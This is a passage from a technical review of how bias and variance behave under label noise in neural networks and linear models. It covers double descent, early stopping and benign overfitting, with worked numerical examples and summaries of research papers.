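The evidence from naturally occurring label errors is less direct. Red Stanford Cars is a set of car photographs in which the wrong labels come from web searches. After discarding unusable images, Xue and colleagues had two versions, with 29 and 71 per cent of labels wrong. They trained Inception-ResNet-v2, whose complex architecture makes its width hard to change, so they instead varied its density, the share of weights that are trained while the rest stay fixed at zero. In both versions, the test loss was lowest at an intermediate density. This supports the idea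 that a smaller model can do better under real label noise, but the experiment did not vary width.

Density, the fraction of weights that are trainable, is related to width but distinct from it. Xue and colleagues proved that in a three-layer version of the linear model, a density of α has exactly the same effect as replacing λ₀ with λ₀/α, so lowering the density is equivalent to strengthening the penalty. But in a ResNet34 trained with half the labels shuffled, tuning the density gave a lower test loss than tuning the weight decay. Wide networks with very few trainable weights had the lowest loss.

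The pattern also appears outside classification. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) reports a final ascent in networks trained to reconstruct their inputs, when the inputs were noisy or the test data came from a different distribution. It suggests a connection to the label-noise result but does not work it out.

### Bias and variance on the same image

Averages over a test set hide how bias and variance are distributed among images. In *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023) measured both for each image. For ImageNet, they trained 20 copies of a 50-layer network, each with its own random initialization and resample of the training set. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained up to 100 copies.

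On images that the networks classified correctly, the squared bias and the variance were roughly equal. Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of the squared bias:

| Dataset | Layers in the network | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.897 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 | 0.901 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.882 | 0.979 |

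An R² of 1 would mean that the line fits every image exactly. A slope of 0.9 means that when the squared bias is 100 times smaller, the variance is about 63 times smaller. On misclassified images, the squared bias was larger than the variance. Because bias was measured against the given test label, a correctly classified image with a wrong label would count as misclassified.

With two classes, if the networks give the wrong class an average probability of m, with standard deviation s, the squared bias is 2m² and the variance is 2s². They are equal when s = m, that is, when the probability varies between networks by as much as its average. For example, if half the networks give the wrong class a probability of 0.02 and the other half give it zero, both terms are 0.0002.

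Chen and colleagues offer two explanations, and neither fully accounts for the pattern. One is calibration of the networks' predictions. Suppose that on some images 90 per cent of the networks are certain of "cat" and 10 per cent are certain of "dog", and that 90 per cent of these images really are cats. The variance is 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18 on each image. The squared bias is 0.02 on the cats and 1.62 on the dogs, so its average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18. Calibration with confident networks therefore makes the two terms equal on average. But in the experiments, the two terms matched on correctly classified images. In this example those are the cats, where the variance is nine times the squared bias.

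The other explanation starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training, in which the last hidden layer maps all training images of a class to nearly the same point and the points for different classes are evenly spaced. Chen and colleagues assumed that the layer maps a test image to its class's point plus random noise, and derived the bias and variance of the resulting predictions. With two classes, the ratio of squared bias to variance is always below about 3, and it falls as the class points move further apart relative to the noise. If s now stands for the distance of a class point from the origin, squared bias and variance are equal at s ≈ 0.9, but at s = 3 the variance is about 15 times the squared bias. The theory predicts that the two terms rise and fall together but are equal only in a narrow range.

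Alignment and the trade-off are claims about different comparisons, although the title of Chen and colleagues' paper sets one against the other. The trade-off concerns how bias and variance change with network size on the same images. Alignment concerns how they vary from image to image when the network size is fixed, and an image that is hard for the network tends to have both high bias and high variance. When Chen and colleagues averaged over all test images and varied the network size, they reproduced the curves of Yang and colleagues, in which bias fell as the network grew while variance rose and then fell.

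The two findings overlap in small networks. The smallest network, which had 8 layers and a single filter in its first stage, was in the range where variance still rose as bias fell, and it showed no alignment. In large networks, the variance was at most about equal to the squared bias on any image, so it made up no more than about half of the squared error. Averaging many large networks could therefore roughly halve the error on the images they already classify correctly, but would reduce it less on the others.

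### Newer measurements

The measurements above date from 2020 to 2023 and cover image classifiers that are small by current standards. Researchers have since mostly studied which part of a network varies, and have not repeated the full split into bias and variance.

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained ten networks at each width on the same noisy labels, from different random starts. They found each test image's nearest neighbour in one network and measured how close the same pair was in another. A score of 0 means that the two networks have the same nearest neighbours, and 1 means that their neighbours are unrelated. In wide networks, the score for the hidden layers fell to nearly zero at every noise level. The score for the outputs, before conversion into probabilities, fell to nearly zero only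 when the labels were clean. With noisy labels it stayed higher, at a level set by the amount of noise. Wide networks thus learn nearly the same features despite the wrong labels, and differ mainly in the last layer.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They classified each held-out image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer, and recorded how often the vote was wrong and how often it disagreed with the network's output. The disagreement rate showed double descent but the vote's error rate did not, which again suggests that double descent arises in the last layer. This also fits the random-feature model, in which training changes only the output weights. However, neither study measures bias and variance. Göring and colleagues' two rates add up to an upper bound on the network's error, and Umar and colleagues'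 neighbour scores ignore the labels.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found no final ascent on a task with an exact rule. They trained two-layer networks with up to 4,097 hidden units to add two numbers modulo 113, and varied the share of wrong answers in the training set. Past the interpolation point, wider networks had equal or better accuracy on correct test answers, and stronger weight decay moved the interpolation point to larger widths. With 80 per cent of the training answers wrong, the networks' raw output was poor. Keeping only the dominant frequency in each hidden unit's weights made test accuracy close to perfect, so the networks had learned the rule as well as memorising the errors.

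This appears to contradict Xue and colleagues, but the settings differ in the task, the penalty and the amount of data, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Liu and Lu used a single random seed by default, so their curves cannot separate bias from variance.

*TPV*, the 2025 study in which wider networks were less sensitive to label noise, slightly perturbs the weights of one trained network, as noisy labels would, and measures how much the test predictions change. This local variance is a narrower measure than the variance from retraining on fresh label noise. The two are equal in linear regression with more weights (d) than examples (n) and inputs scaled to have uncorrelated components of equal size. Both are then about σ²n/d when d is much larger than n. For a nonlinear network they can differ, because retraining may end at a distant solution that small perturbations never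 reach.

### Large language models

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent of the Yang experiment for a large language model. It would require training several copies at each of several widths, on separate data, and training even one leading model is extremely expensive. The closest work is by Hägele and colleagues, but they measure variance by sampling a fixed model repeatedly, which leaves out the effect of errors in the training data.

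In one experiment, they did train models of increasing size, teaching small transformers to imitate an optimisation algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a quadratic function. The models wrote each step as text, digit by digit. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Yang and colleagues saw the reverse at the largest widths, where variance was falling and made up a small part of the error. But the variance in the transformer experiment came from running the same model from different starting points, with its errors accumulating along the way, so the experiment does not show whether separately trained transformers would disagree more or less as they grow.

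Label noise is harder to define for language models. Many next words can be legitimate in a given context, so the intrinsic noise is large and unknown, and any bias measured against the actual next word would include it. A study of variance alone would avoid this problem, because measuring variance requires no labels.

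## How bias and variance change during training

Early in training, most of a network's error comes from its random starting weights. This part shrinks as training continues, while label noise gradually has more effect on the weights. Researchers who analyse gradient training call the remaining starting error the bias error and the error added by label noise the variance error. The names come from statistics, but these definitions don't average over retrained networks, and the values can differ from the squared bias and variance in the earlier sections.

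### Splitting a training run

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression*, studied linear regression in which every training step uses one new example. Let w⋆ be the weights with the lowest risk. They compare the real run with two imaginary runs that receive the same inputs in the same order:

- The noise-free run starts from the real starting weights, but every label equals the prediction of w⋆. Its excess risk is the bias error.
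- The run from the optimum starts at w⋆ and receives the noisy labels. Its excess risk is the variance error.

Each update is linear in the weights and the labels, so the real run's deviation from w⋆ is always the sum of the deviations in the imaginary runs.

The simplest case is estimating a single number w⋆ from labels w⋆ + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance 1. Each step moves the estimate w a tenth of the way towards a new label (a step size of 0.1), so

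wₜ − w⋆ = 0.9(wₜ₋₁ − w⋆) + 0.1εₜ.

If the starting error is 1, the noise-free run has a squared error of 0.81ᵗ after t steps. The run from the optimum has an expected squared error of 0.01(1 + 0.81 + … + 0.81ᵗ⁻¹), which equals (1 − 0.81ᵗ)/19. After 5 steps the bias error is 0.349 and the variance error is 0.034. After 20 steps they are 0.015 and 0.052.

The variance error levels off at 1/19, or about 0.053, because each step shrinks the effect of earlier label errors but adds the effect of a new one. Halving the step size lowers this limit to 0.026 but leaves a bias error of 0.129 after 20 steps.

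Averaging the estimates from all the steps removes the limit, and Zou and colleagues prove their theorems for this average. After 20 steps, the average has a bias error of 0.193, because it still includes the poor early estimates, and a variance error of 0.019. After 200 steps, its total error is 0.007, while the error of the latest estimate remains at 0.053.

### Why the general result is an upper bound

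Squaring the sum of two distances gives a cross term. In the one-number case, this term averages to zero because the label errors have mean zero and are independent of the starting error. The total after 5 steps is therefore exactly 0.349 + 0.034 = 0.383.

Zou and colleagues also allow a linear model that cannot represent the true function. If the best straight line runs below a curve at large inputs, the labels there are systematically above the line. These errors count as noise in the split, but they depend on the input, and so does the amount by which each step shrinks the starting error. Their product need not average to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the cross term and gives

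excess risk ≤ (√bias error + √variance error)².

The right-hand side is at most twice the sum of the two errors. In the one-number case, it is 0.602 after 5 steps, while the true total is 0.383. If the label errors average zero at every input, the cross term is zero and the sum of the two errors equals the true total.

The bias error still includes randomness from sampling the inputs. Suppose the label is w⋆x + ε, the input x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the initial distance from w⋆ is 1. In the noise-free run, each step multiplies this distance by 1 − 0.1x². The square of that factor averages 0.83, so the bias error after 20 steps is 0.83²⁰ = 0.024. If we averaged the estimates over many runs, the distance would be 0.9²⁰ = 0.122, and its square, 0.015, is the squared bias in the statistical sense. The other 0.009 is variance between runs with different inputs, which the split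 includes in the bias error, as fixed design does.

The main theorem of Zou and colleagues separates an "effective bias" from an "effective variance". The effective bias is the error that gradient descent would leave if it used the whole distribution at each step. The effective variance contains the label noise and the effect of random inputs on the starting error, so it does not vanish when the labels are clean.

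The theorem also shows how the variance error depends on the inputs. Let λᵢ be the variance of the inputs along direction i, h the step size and N the number of steps. Up to constants, label noise contributes

σ²[k/N + h²N × (sum of λᵢ² over the weak directions)],

where k counts the strong directions, those with λᵢ ≥ 1/(hN). Take 10 directions of variance 0.1 and 10,000 of variance 0.0001, with h = 0.1. After 1,000 steps the threshold is 0.01, so k = 10 and the noise contributes 0.011σ², although the model has ten times as many weights as examples. After 100,000 steps the threshold has dropped to 0.0001 and all 10,010 directions count as strong. The noise then contributes about 0.1σ². Longer training at a constant step size has let the noise into directions it had barely touched before.

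### Early stopping

In the one-number case with a new label at every step, the total error falls throughout, so stopping early doesn't help. Engineers usually have a fixed training set and go through it many times. Suppose we have only four labels and the true value is 1. The estimate starts at 0, and every step moves it a tenth of the way towards the mean of the four labels. The bias error is the same as before, but the variance error is now (1 − 0.9ᵗ)²/4.

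| Steps | Bias error | Variance error, new label each step | Total | Variance error, same four labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.383 | 0.042 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.046 | 0.168 | 0.106 | 0.228 |
| 15 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.093 | 0.158 | 0.200 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.193 | 0.208 |
| 40 | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

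With the same four labels, it is best to stop after 15 steps, when the estimate is 0.79 times the mean of the labels. This is close to the best factor in the earlier shrinkage example, 0.8. Stopping earlier leaves more bias error but less variance error. The best stopping time is earlier when the labels are noisier (7 steps if their variance is 4) and later when the starting point is further from the target (34 steps if the true value is 3).

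With a single weight, stopping gradient descent after t steps gives the same result as some ridge penalty. With several directions, the two methods shrink the weights differently. For example, if a strong direction has input variance 1 and a weak one has 0.01, 100 steps of gradient descent with step size 0.1 recover 99.997 per cent of the least-squares weight along the strong direction and 9.5 per cent along the weak one. A ridge penalty that recovers a similar 9.1 per cent along the weak direction recovers only 90.9 per cent along the strong one. If the true function lies along the strong direction and has variance 1, the ridge penalty leaves a squared bias of 0.008, while gradient descent leaves almost none.

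Wu, Bartlett and colleagues compared gradient descent with ridge regression in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2026, first version 2025). They assumed that the linear model is correct, that the inputs have light tails, and that the signal is at most a constant times as strong as the noise. They proved that for every such problem and every ridge penalty, some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess risk within a constant factor of ridge regression's. On some problems, however, ridge regression's excess risk falls more slowly with the sample size n than gradient descent's, by a power of n, even with the best penalty. A 2019 theorem had given the constant factor as 1.69, but only on average over true weights that are equally likely to point in any direction.

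The constant factor matters in practice because ridge regression can still be somewhat better on a given problem. The comparison also does not provide a way to find the stopping time.

Wu and colleagues found no such ranking between gradient descent on the whole training set and stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. In the problem they use to show that the single pass can do better, all the signal lies in one direction, and there are at least n² other, very weak directions. Gradient descent on the whole set can fit each label partly through that training example's own weak components, which acts like a ridge penalty that no stopping time removes. Its excess risk falls no faster than n^(−0.2), even without label noise, while that of the single pass falls as (log n)/n. This is an existence proof with little bearing on practice, since the formulas, ignoring constants, give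 the single pass lower excess risk only beyond roughly 10²⁹ examples.

### From linear models to networks

In *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD*, Liu, Suykens and Cevher (2021) split the excess risk of the random-feature model, in which only the output weights are trained, into bias and variance. They averaged the output weights over a single pass through n examples. Their label errors have mean zero, so the excess risk is exactly the sum of bias error and variance error. They measured excess risk relative to the best predictor with the same random features, which leaves out the approximation error.

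With a constant step size, their bound on the bias error is of order 1/n and does not depend on the number of features p. Their bound on the variance error grows as p/n until p reaches n. Beyond that it is of order 1 + n/p, so it falls towards a constant as the network widens. These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they reproduce the shape of double descent but do not predict the height of the peak.

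The bias error has no peak, although the random-feature model's error peaks even with clean labels, because Liu and colleagues define noise as everything the best random-feature predictor fails to explain. This includes the part of the true function that the features cannot represent. Near the interpolation point, this misfit behaves like label noise, and here it goes into the variance error. But the misfit depends on the input, so when it is large, the bias and variance errors add up to the excess risk only approximately.

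The experiment used 600 images of handwritten 3s and 7s. Test error peaked where the number of features equalled the number of images, both for stochastic gradient descent and for the exact minimum-norm solution. Stochastic gradient descent did slightly worse. A single pass over the data is too short to get near interpolation from an arbitrary starting point, so training started close to the minimum-norm solution. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about training from scratch.

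Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, analysed networks whose hidden layer learns. They asked how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced. If it changes little, its risk must be close to its training error. This gives a bound on the risk without any split into bias and variance, yet the bound has the same two tendencies. After T steps with a constant step size, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the excess risk is at most of order

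D²/T + σ²T/n,

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best weights. Longer training lowers D²/T and raises σ²T/n. With D = σ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the sum is 0.101 after 10 steps, 0.02 after 100 and 0.101 after 1,000. At the best stopping time both terms are of order 1/√n, so the risk converges to the Bayes risk as the data grow.

The proof requires a network width of order T⁵, where T is the number of training steps. For 100 steps, that is on the order of 10 billion hidden units. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the true function and that its activation function is smooth, which excludes the common rectified linear unit.

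### Shallow networks that fit the noise

An upper bound that rises with training time does not prove that the error rises. Two theoretical papers from 2025 showed that late training can actually do harm in networks with one hidden layer.

In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) built inputs from two patches, one containing a fixed pattern whose sign gives the true class and the other containing random noise. They flipped some of the training labels and trained a small convolutional network by gradient descent. In the first stage, the network learns the pattern and predicts the true class of every training example, so its predictions disagree with the training labels on exactly the flipped examples. In the second stage, the training loss approaches zero, which requires the network to memorise the noise patches of many flipped examples.

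They proved that the test error on true labels is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates, or 0.1 when both rates are 0.2. Stopping at the end of the first stage makes the error almost zero when the patches have far more dimensions than there are examples. At that point, every correctly labelled example has a loss below ln 2 and every flipped example has a loss above it.

The lower bound depends on an unusual test set. Each test input reuses a noise patch from the training set, with some fresh noise added, to imitate misleading features that recur in real data. If the network has memorised that patch with a wrong label, it can predict the same wrong label for the test input. This error cannot occur with completely fresh patches, and the theorem does not show that memorisation does harm in that case. In a less artificial experiment, Han and colleagues trained a deeper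 network on photographs of aeroplanes and cars with a fifth of the labels flipped. Its accuracy on the flipped examples first dropped and then climbed to 100 per cent, but its test accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on clean labels.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, asked when the harm begins. In their problem, the label depends on a single hidden direction in the input, plus Gaussian noise, and the number of training examples grows with the number of weights. When the output weights start small, a network of width p passes through three periods:

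1. At times of order 1, the network finds the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together.
2. Until times of order p, the training error declines slowly and the test error stays roughly constant.
3. From times of order p, the network fits the noise. The training error goes to zero and the test error rises to that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data.

In the last period, called "feature unlearning", the network loses the direction it had found. Overfitting is delayed because fitting noise requires output weights of order √p, which grow slowly. The time before a network overfits grows in proportion to its width, even though wider networks have more capacity to memorise. An engineer who stops training at a fixed time may therefore see overfitting in a narrow network but not in a wide one.

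The starting weights also affect the test error. If the output weights start at order √p, the error levels off when the network has learned only a linear approximation to the true function. Most of these results come from a statistical-physics calculation that replaces the network's errors with Gaussian ones. Simulations of real two-layer networks agreed well with the calculation, and Montanari and Urbani proved two simpler results that support it.

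### Deep networks that are not harmed

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that the harm largely disappears in larger and deeper networks. Their CIFAR-10 training set had 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. They tracked the test error on new cats and dogs and the share of training cars whose assigned labels the network did not yet predict. The networks had about 1, 10 or 100 trained weights per image. Each curve averages about 30 runs on the same training set, with different starting weights and batch orders.

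The test error of networks with fixed random features, and of smaller or shallower trained networks, fell and then rose as they fitted the cars' labels, which matches the theory above. Larger convolutional and residual networks, with at least four layers, reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every car's label, and another thousand or so epochs barely raised it.

The noise from the cars is easy to isolate because a network can memorise them without changing how it classifies cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment, this time randomly labelling a fifth of the cats and dogs. Half of those labels were right by chance, so about 10 per cent of all labels were wrong. The deeper networks at the two larger sizes again did best after fitting all the random labels. Some of them then got visibly worse, though less than the shallow ones. When training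 used cross-entropy, randomly shifted and mirrored images, and a decaying step size, the test error stayed close to its best value.

The result also held across different optimisers, batch sizes and training-set sizes, and with up to 80 per cent of labels random. The final test error varied a great deal across these settings, but it did not rise much late in training. This seems at odds with the 2021 experiments on epochwise double descent, in which wide networks did best with early stopping when 10 per cent of labels were random. Whether test error rises late in training may depend on the task or the training recipe.

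"Fitted" here means the network assigned every randomly labelled image to its given class. The squared training loss was still above zero and falling after 1,500 epochs. In Montanari and Urbani's theory, overfitting in a large network can take a very long time to appear, so longer training could still have caused harm. These runs also don't separate bias from variance, which would require new training sets.

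### A theory where the end can be the best point

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then looked for a solvable model in which full training is optimal. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels are the sign of a linear function g(x) = w·x/√d, and the rest are random signs, so the flip rate is ε/2. The predictor is a kernel method trained by gradient descent with tiny steps, squared loss and no regularization penalty. The number of examples grows in proportion to d.

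In this limit, any smooth kernel that depends on the angle between inputs behaves like the sum of two parts. The linear part learns g. The other part affects only the similarity of an input to itself, because two different inputs in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. This part lets the predictor memorise random labels by adjusting its output at each training point without changing its output at new points. Let b be the size of this memorising part relative to the linear part.

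The error on true labels at any moment is

error = arccos(m/√q)/π,

where m is the alignment, the average of f(x)g(x) over new inputs, and q is the prediction size, the average of f(x)². At new inputs f and g are jointly Gaussian and g has variance 1, so m/√q is their correlation. Two Gaussian variables with correlation r have opposite signs with probability arccos(r)/π.

The classification error is not a sum of a bias term and a variance term, because m and q enter it as a ratio. Doubling the predictor's output doubles m and quadruples q, which leaves the error unchanged. With m = 0.6 and q = 0.5, for example, doubling leaves the error at 17.7 per cent but raises the mean squared distance between f and g from 0.3 to 0.6.

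The prediction size q splits into parts from the signal, the noise and the starting weights, but their effects on the error are not additive. If m = 0.6 and the signal contributes 0.4 to q, the error without noise is 10.2 per cent. Adding 0.1 of noise variance raises the error by 7.5 percentage points, and adding another 0.1 raises it by 4.0. During training m and q both grow, and the error falls as long as m grows by a larger percentage than √q.

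At the end of training, the predictor fits every label exactly. At new inputs, however, it recovers only a share s/(s + b) of the least-squares weight along a direction of strength s in the training inputs. This is ridge regression on the linear part with penalty b. The memorising part thus acts as a built-in penalty, and the best value for b is

b_c = (1 − a²)/a², with a² = (2/π)(1 − ε)².

Here a² is the share of the label variance that a linear function can explain, so b_c is the ratio of unexplained to explained variance. The best ridge penalty in the example with four labels was also a noise-to-signal ratio. b_c is 0.94 with 10 per cent random labels and 1.45 with 20 per cent.

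For 10 per cent random labels, 1.5 examples per dimension and a start from zero, the formulas give these errors:

| Memorising part b | Regime | Error just after the start | Error when fully trained | Best time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rule-dominated (b < b_c) | 27.0% | 26.9% | Before the end |
| 0.94 | Critical (b = b_c) | 27.0% | 24.6% | The end |
| 5 | Fact-dominated (b > b_c) | 27.0% | 25.6% | The end |

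Training fits the weakest input directions last, and whether this helps depends on b. With b = 0.1, the prediction along the weakest direction has almost six times as much variance per unit of signal as along the strongest, so fitting it late adds mostly noise and the error rises. When b is above b_c, the weakest directions have the least variance per unit of signal, so the error keeps falling until training ends. The final predictor is still worse than it could be because the built-in penalty is too strong.

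At b_c, the fully trained predictor has the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. A rule-dominated kernel with optimal early stopping comes close to this error but never reaches it, because early stopping does not shrink the directions in quite the right proportions. The same kernel with a ridge penalty of the right size does reach it. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' constant factor. Ridge regression has an advantage in this model because the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

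The boundary b_c depends only on the share of random labels. The number of examples per dimension and the size of the starting weights affect how much harm training too long does, but not whether it does harm. The harm can be small. For a kernel with b = 1.89, early stopping helps only when more than 26 per cent of labels are random, and the largest benefit Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mark on their map is 0.4 percentage points. Simulations with the full nonlinear kernel agreed with the formulas. On the cat, dog and car images, some kernel widths produced curves that rose late in training and others did not.

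None of this explains why the deep networks behaved as they did. The kernel in the theory is fixed before training, so whoever chooses it also sets the balance between learning the rule and memorising exceptions. A deep network would have to reach a similar balance while learning its own features. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open whether it does, and whether depth, size or the training algorithm is responsible. Their boundary also holds for some correlated inputs, but not when the true function aligns with the directions in which the inputs vary most, as may well be the case for images. The theorem also does not imply that the final error is near the Bayes risk. Here the final error is 24.6 per cent on true labels, even though those labels are perfectly predictable.

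## Networks that fit every noisy label

In regression, a predictor that fits every training label exactly has a variance of σ² at each training input, where "variance" means the part caused by label noise with the training inputs held fixed. At new inputs the variance can be far smaller or far larger, depending on how much each noisy label affects nearby predictions.

### Copying the nearest label

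The simplest predictor of this kind, one nearest neighbour, outputs the label of the closest training example. Since it puts all its weight on one label, the formula σ²‖v‖² gives a variance of σ² everywhere. As the training set grows, the closest example gets arbitrarily close and the bias disappears, leaving an excess risk of σ².

For classification, suppose the input determines the true class and the flip rate is 0.2. With plenty of data, the closest example almost always has the right true class, but its label is wrong with probability 0.2, so the prediction is wrong about the true class with the same probability. By the earlier relation, the error on observed labels is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, compared with a Bayes error of 0.20. Under Domingos's definitions, the bias is zero because most retrainings pick the right class, and the variance is 0.2.

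A vote among the three closest examples lowers the error on true labels from 0.2 to 0.104. If the number of voting examples grows slowly with the data, the error falls to the Bayes error, but the predictor no longer fits its training labels.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by how their expected risk changes as the training set grows without limit while the problem stays fixed.

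| Kind of overfitting | Limit of the risk in regression | Limit of the error with K equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The Bayes risk | The Bayes error |
| Tempered | Finite, but above the Bayes risk | Between the Bayes error and 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing |

Overfitting is tempered for one nearest neighbour but catastrophic for a polynomial with enough terms to pass through every training point, because the polynomial swings wildly between the points.

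These definitions describe a limit, so you cannot tell which kind applies from a single trained network. They also cover predictors that do not fit their training labels. For example, a network too small to represent the true function counts as tempered because of its approximation error, even with clean labels.

### Where linear regression hides the noise

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when fitting noisy labels exactly is harmless in linear regression with more weights than examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the data exactly, and they analysed the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

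Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. For a cut-off k, define

r_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k) / λ_{k+1},

R_k = (sum of λᵢ for i > k)² / (sum of λᵢ² for i > k).

Both measure how many directions lie beyond the cut-off, giving less credit to the weaker ones. If those directions all have the same variance, r_k and R_k both equal their number. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. If k\* is at most a small fraction of n, the variance is, up to constants,

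σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}).

Bartlett and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same form, so the expression is accurate up to constant factors. If k\* is larger than a constant fraction of the sample size, the excess risk is at least a constant times σ².

The first term is the cost of ordinary regression on the k\* strong directions. The second is the cost of hiding the label errors in the weak ones. To see where it comes from, take p weak directions of variance λ and nothing else. Each input has a squared length of about pλ, and any two inputs are almost perpendicular. The smallest weights that reproduce the label errors ε₁, …, εₙ are then roughly the sum of εᵢxᵢ/(pλ), so the prediction at a new input x is the sum of εᵢ(xᵢ·x)/(pλ). Each product xᵢ·x has variance pλ², which gives

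variance = n × σ² × pλ²/(pλ)² = σ²n/p.

At a training input, xᵢ·xᵢ is about pλ, and the prediction contains the whole error εᵢ. At a new input, the contributions of the n errors are small and mostly cancel.

Now take 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions of variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones of variance 0.0001. The bound gives 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000, or about 0.02σ² up to constants. The constants can be filled in with an approximate formula that Mallinar and colleagues take from statistical physics. First find the number κ for which the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) equals n. Then Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) is the share of the true weight along direction i that the predictor recovers, and the risk on noisy labels is about

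[σ² + sum of (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ²] × n/(n − sum of Lᵢ²),

where vᵢ² is the variance of the true function along direction i. In the example κ = 0.01 and the sum of Lᵢ² is 19.6, so label noise adds 0.020σ² to the Bayes risk. Ordinary regression on the 10 strong directions alone would have added about 0.010σ². Fitting all 1,000 label errors therefore costs only another 0.01σ². With 10,000 weak directions it costs much more, and the variance is about 0.12σ².

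### Why the bias needs its own condition

As in Wu and colleagues' example, the weak directions also act like a ridge penalty on the strong ones. Here the penalty equals the total variance of the weak directions. Because this penalty can add bias, the excess risk can be large even when its variance term is small. The next table changes only the variance of each weak direction in the example. The true function lies in the strong directions and has variance 1.

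| Variance of each weak direction | Total weak variance | Share of the true weights recovered | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.020σ² |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.008 | 0.018σ² |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.013σ² |

The predictor in the last row has the lowest variance but recovers only half of the true weights. Bartlett and colleagues therefore also require r₀/n to be small, where r₀ is the total variance of the inputs divided by the largest λ. The value of r₀/n is 0.02 in the first row and 1.01 in the last.

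The two conditions are hard to satisfy together, because low variance requires many weak directions of similar strength, while low bias requires their total strength to be small. Few fixed infinite sequences of λᵢ satisfy both. Among those of the form i^(−α)(ln(i + 1))^(−β), only α = 1 with β > 1 works. Far more choices of λᵢ work when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the typical case of benign overfitting.

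*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to exact fits chosen by minimising other measures of the weights' size. Its conditions match the earlier ones for the usual measure. For some of the other measures, the results differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

Bartlett and colleagues cautioned against applying their theorem directly to networks. It requires the inputs to have independent components after a rotation, and the gradient features of a network near its starting weights do not meet that condition.

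### Networks whose input dimension grows

Li, Zhou and Gretton (2021), in *Towards an Understanding of Benign Overfitting in Neural Networks*, analysed a random-feature model with p rectified linear units (ReLU). The output weights are the smallest that fit every label. The input dimension d grows with n, but more slowly, and each training input contains added random noise with standard deviation τ. This input noise plays the part of the weak directions. The authors assumed that the network can represent the true function, so there is no approximation error. Leaving out constants, they found

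variance of order σ²p/(nd), squared bias at most of order √(log p / n) + d²τ/n.

They gave matching upper and lower bounds for the variance but only an upper bound for the bias. If d = √n, τ = 1/d and p is a fixed multiple of n, the excess risk falls roughly as 1/√n, close to the best possible worst-case rate. If d stays fixed as n grows, the variance does not go to zero.

The variance bound also grows with width. Li and colleagues concluded that the excess risk starts to rise again once the number of hidden units, p, passes the order of nd, which is always below n². With 10,000 examples and 100 input variables, nd is one million.

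A lower bound proportional to p must fail for wide enough networks. With the data fixed, this predictor converges to kernel regression with a fixed kernel as the width grows, and the variance of kernel regression is finite for a given training set with an invertible kernel matrix. The upper bound is also hard to reconcile with Adlam and Pennington's formulas, which give a label-noise variance of about 1.1σ² at two hidden units per example. At the same width, the upper bound gives a variance of order σ²/d, which vanishes as d grows. The input noise and the slower growth of d may explain some of the difference.

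Ju, Lin and Shroff (2021), in *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models*, found no such rise. They studied two-layer ReLU networks in the linear approximation around the starting weights, training only the hidden layer. For functions this model can learn, their bound on the error falls towards a limit as the width grows, as did the error in a simulation with 50 examples and two input variables. Their bound is of little use for studying label noise, however, because its noise term grows with the number of examples. For functions the model cannot learn, the error stays above a fixed level however much data there is. Without bias terms (constants added inside each unit), a shallow ReLU network can represent only linear and even functions.

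### Networks whose input dimension stays fixed

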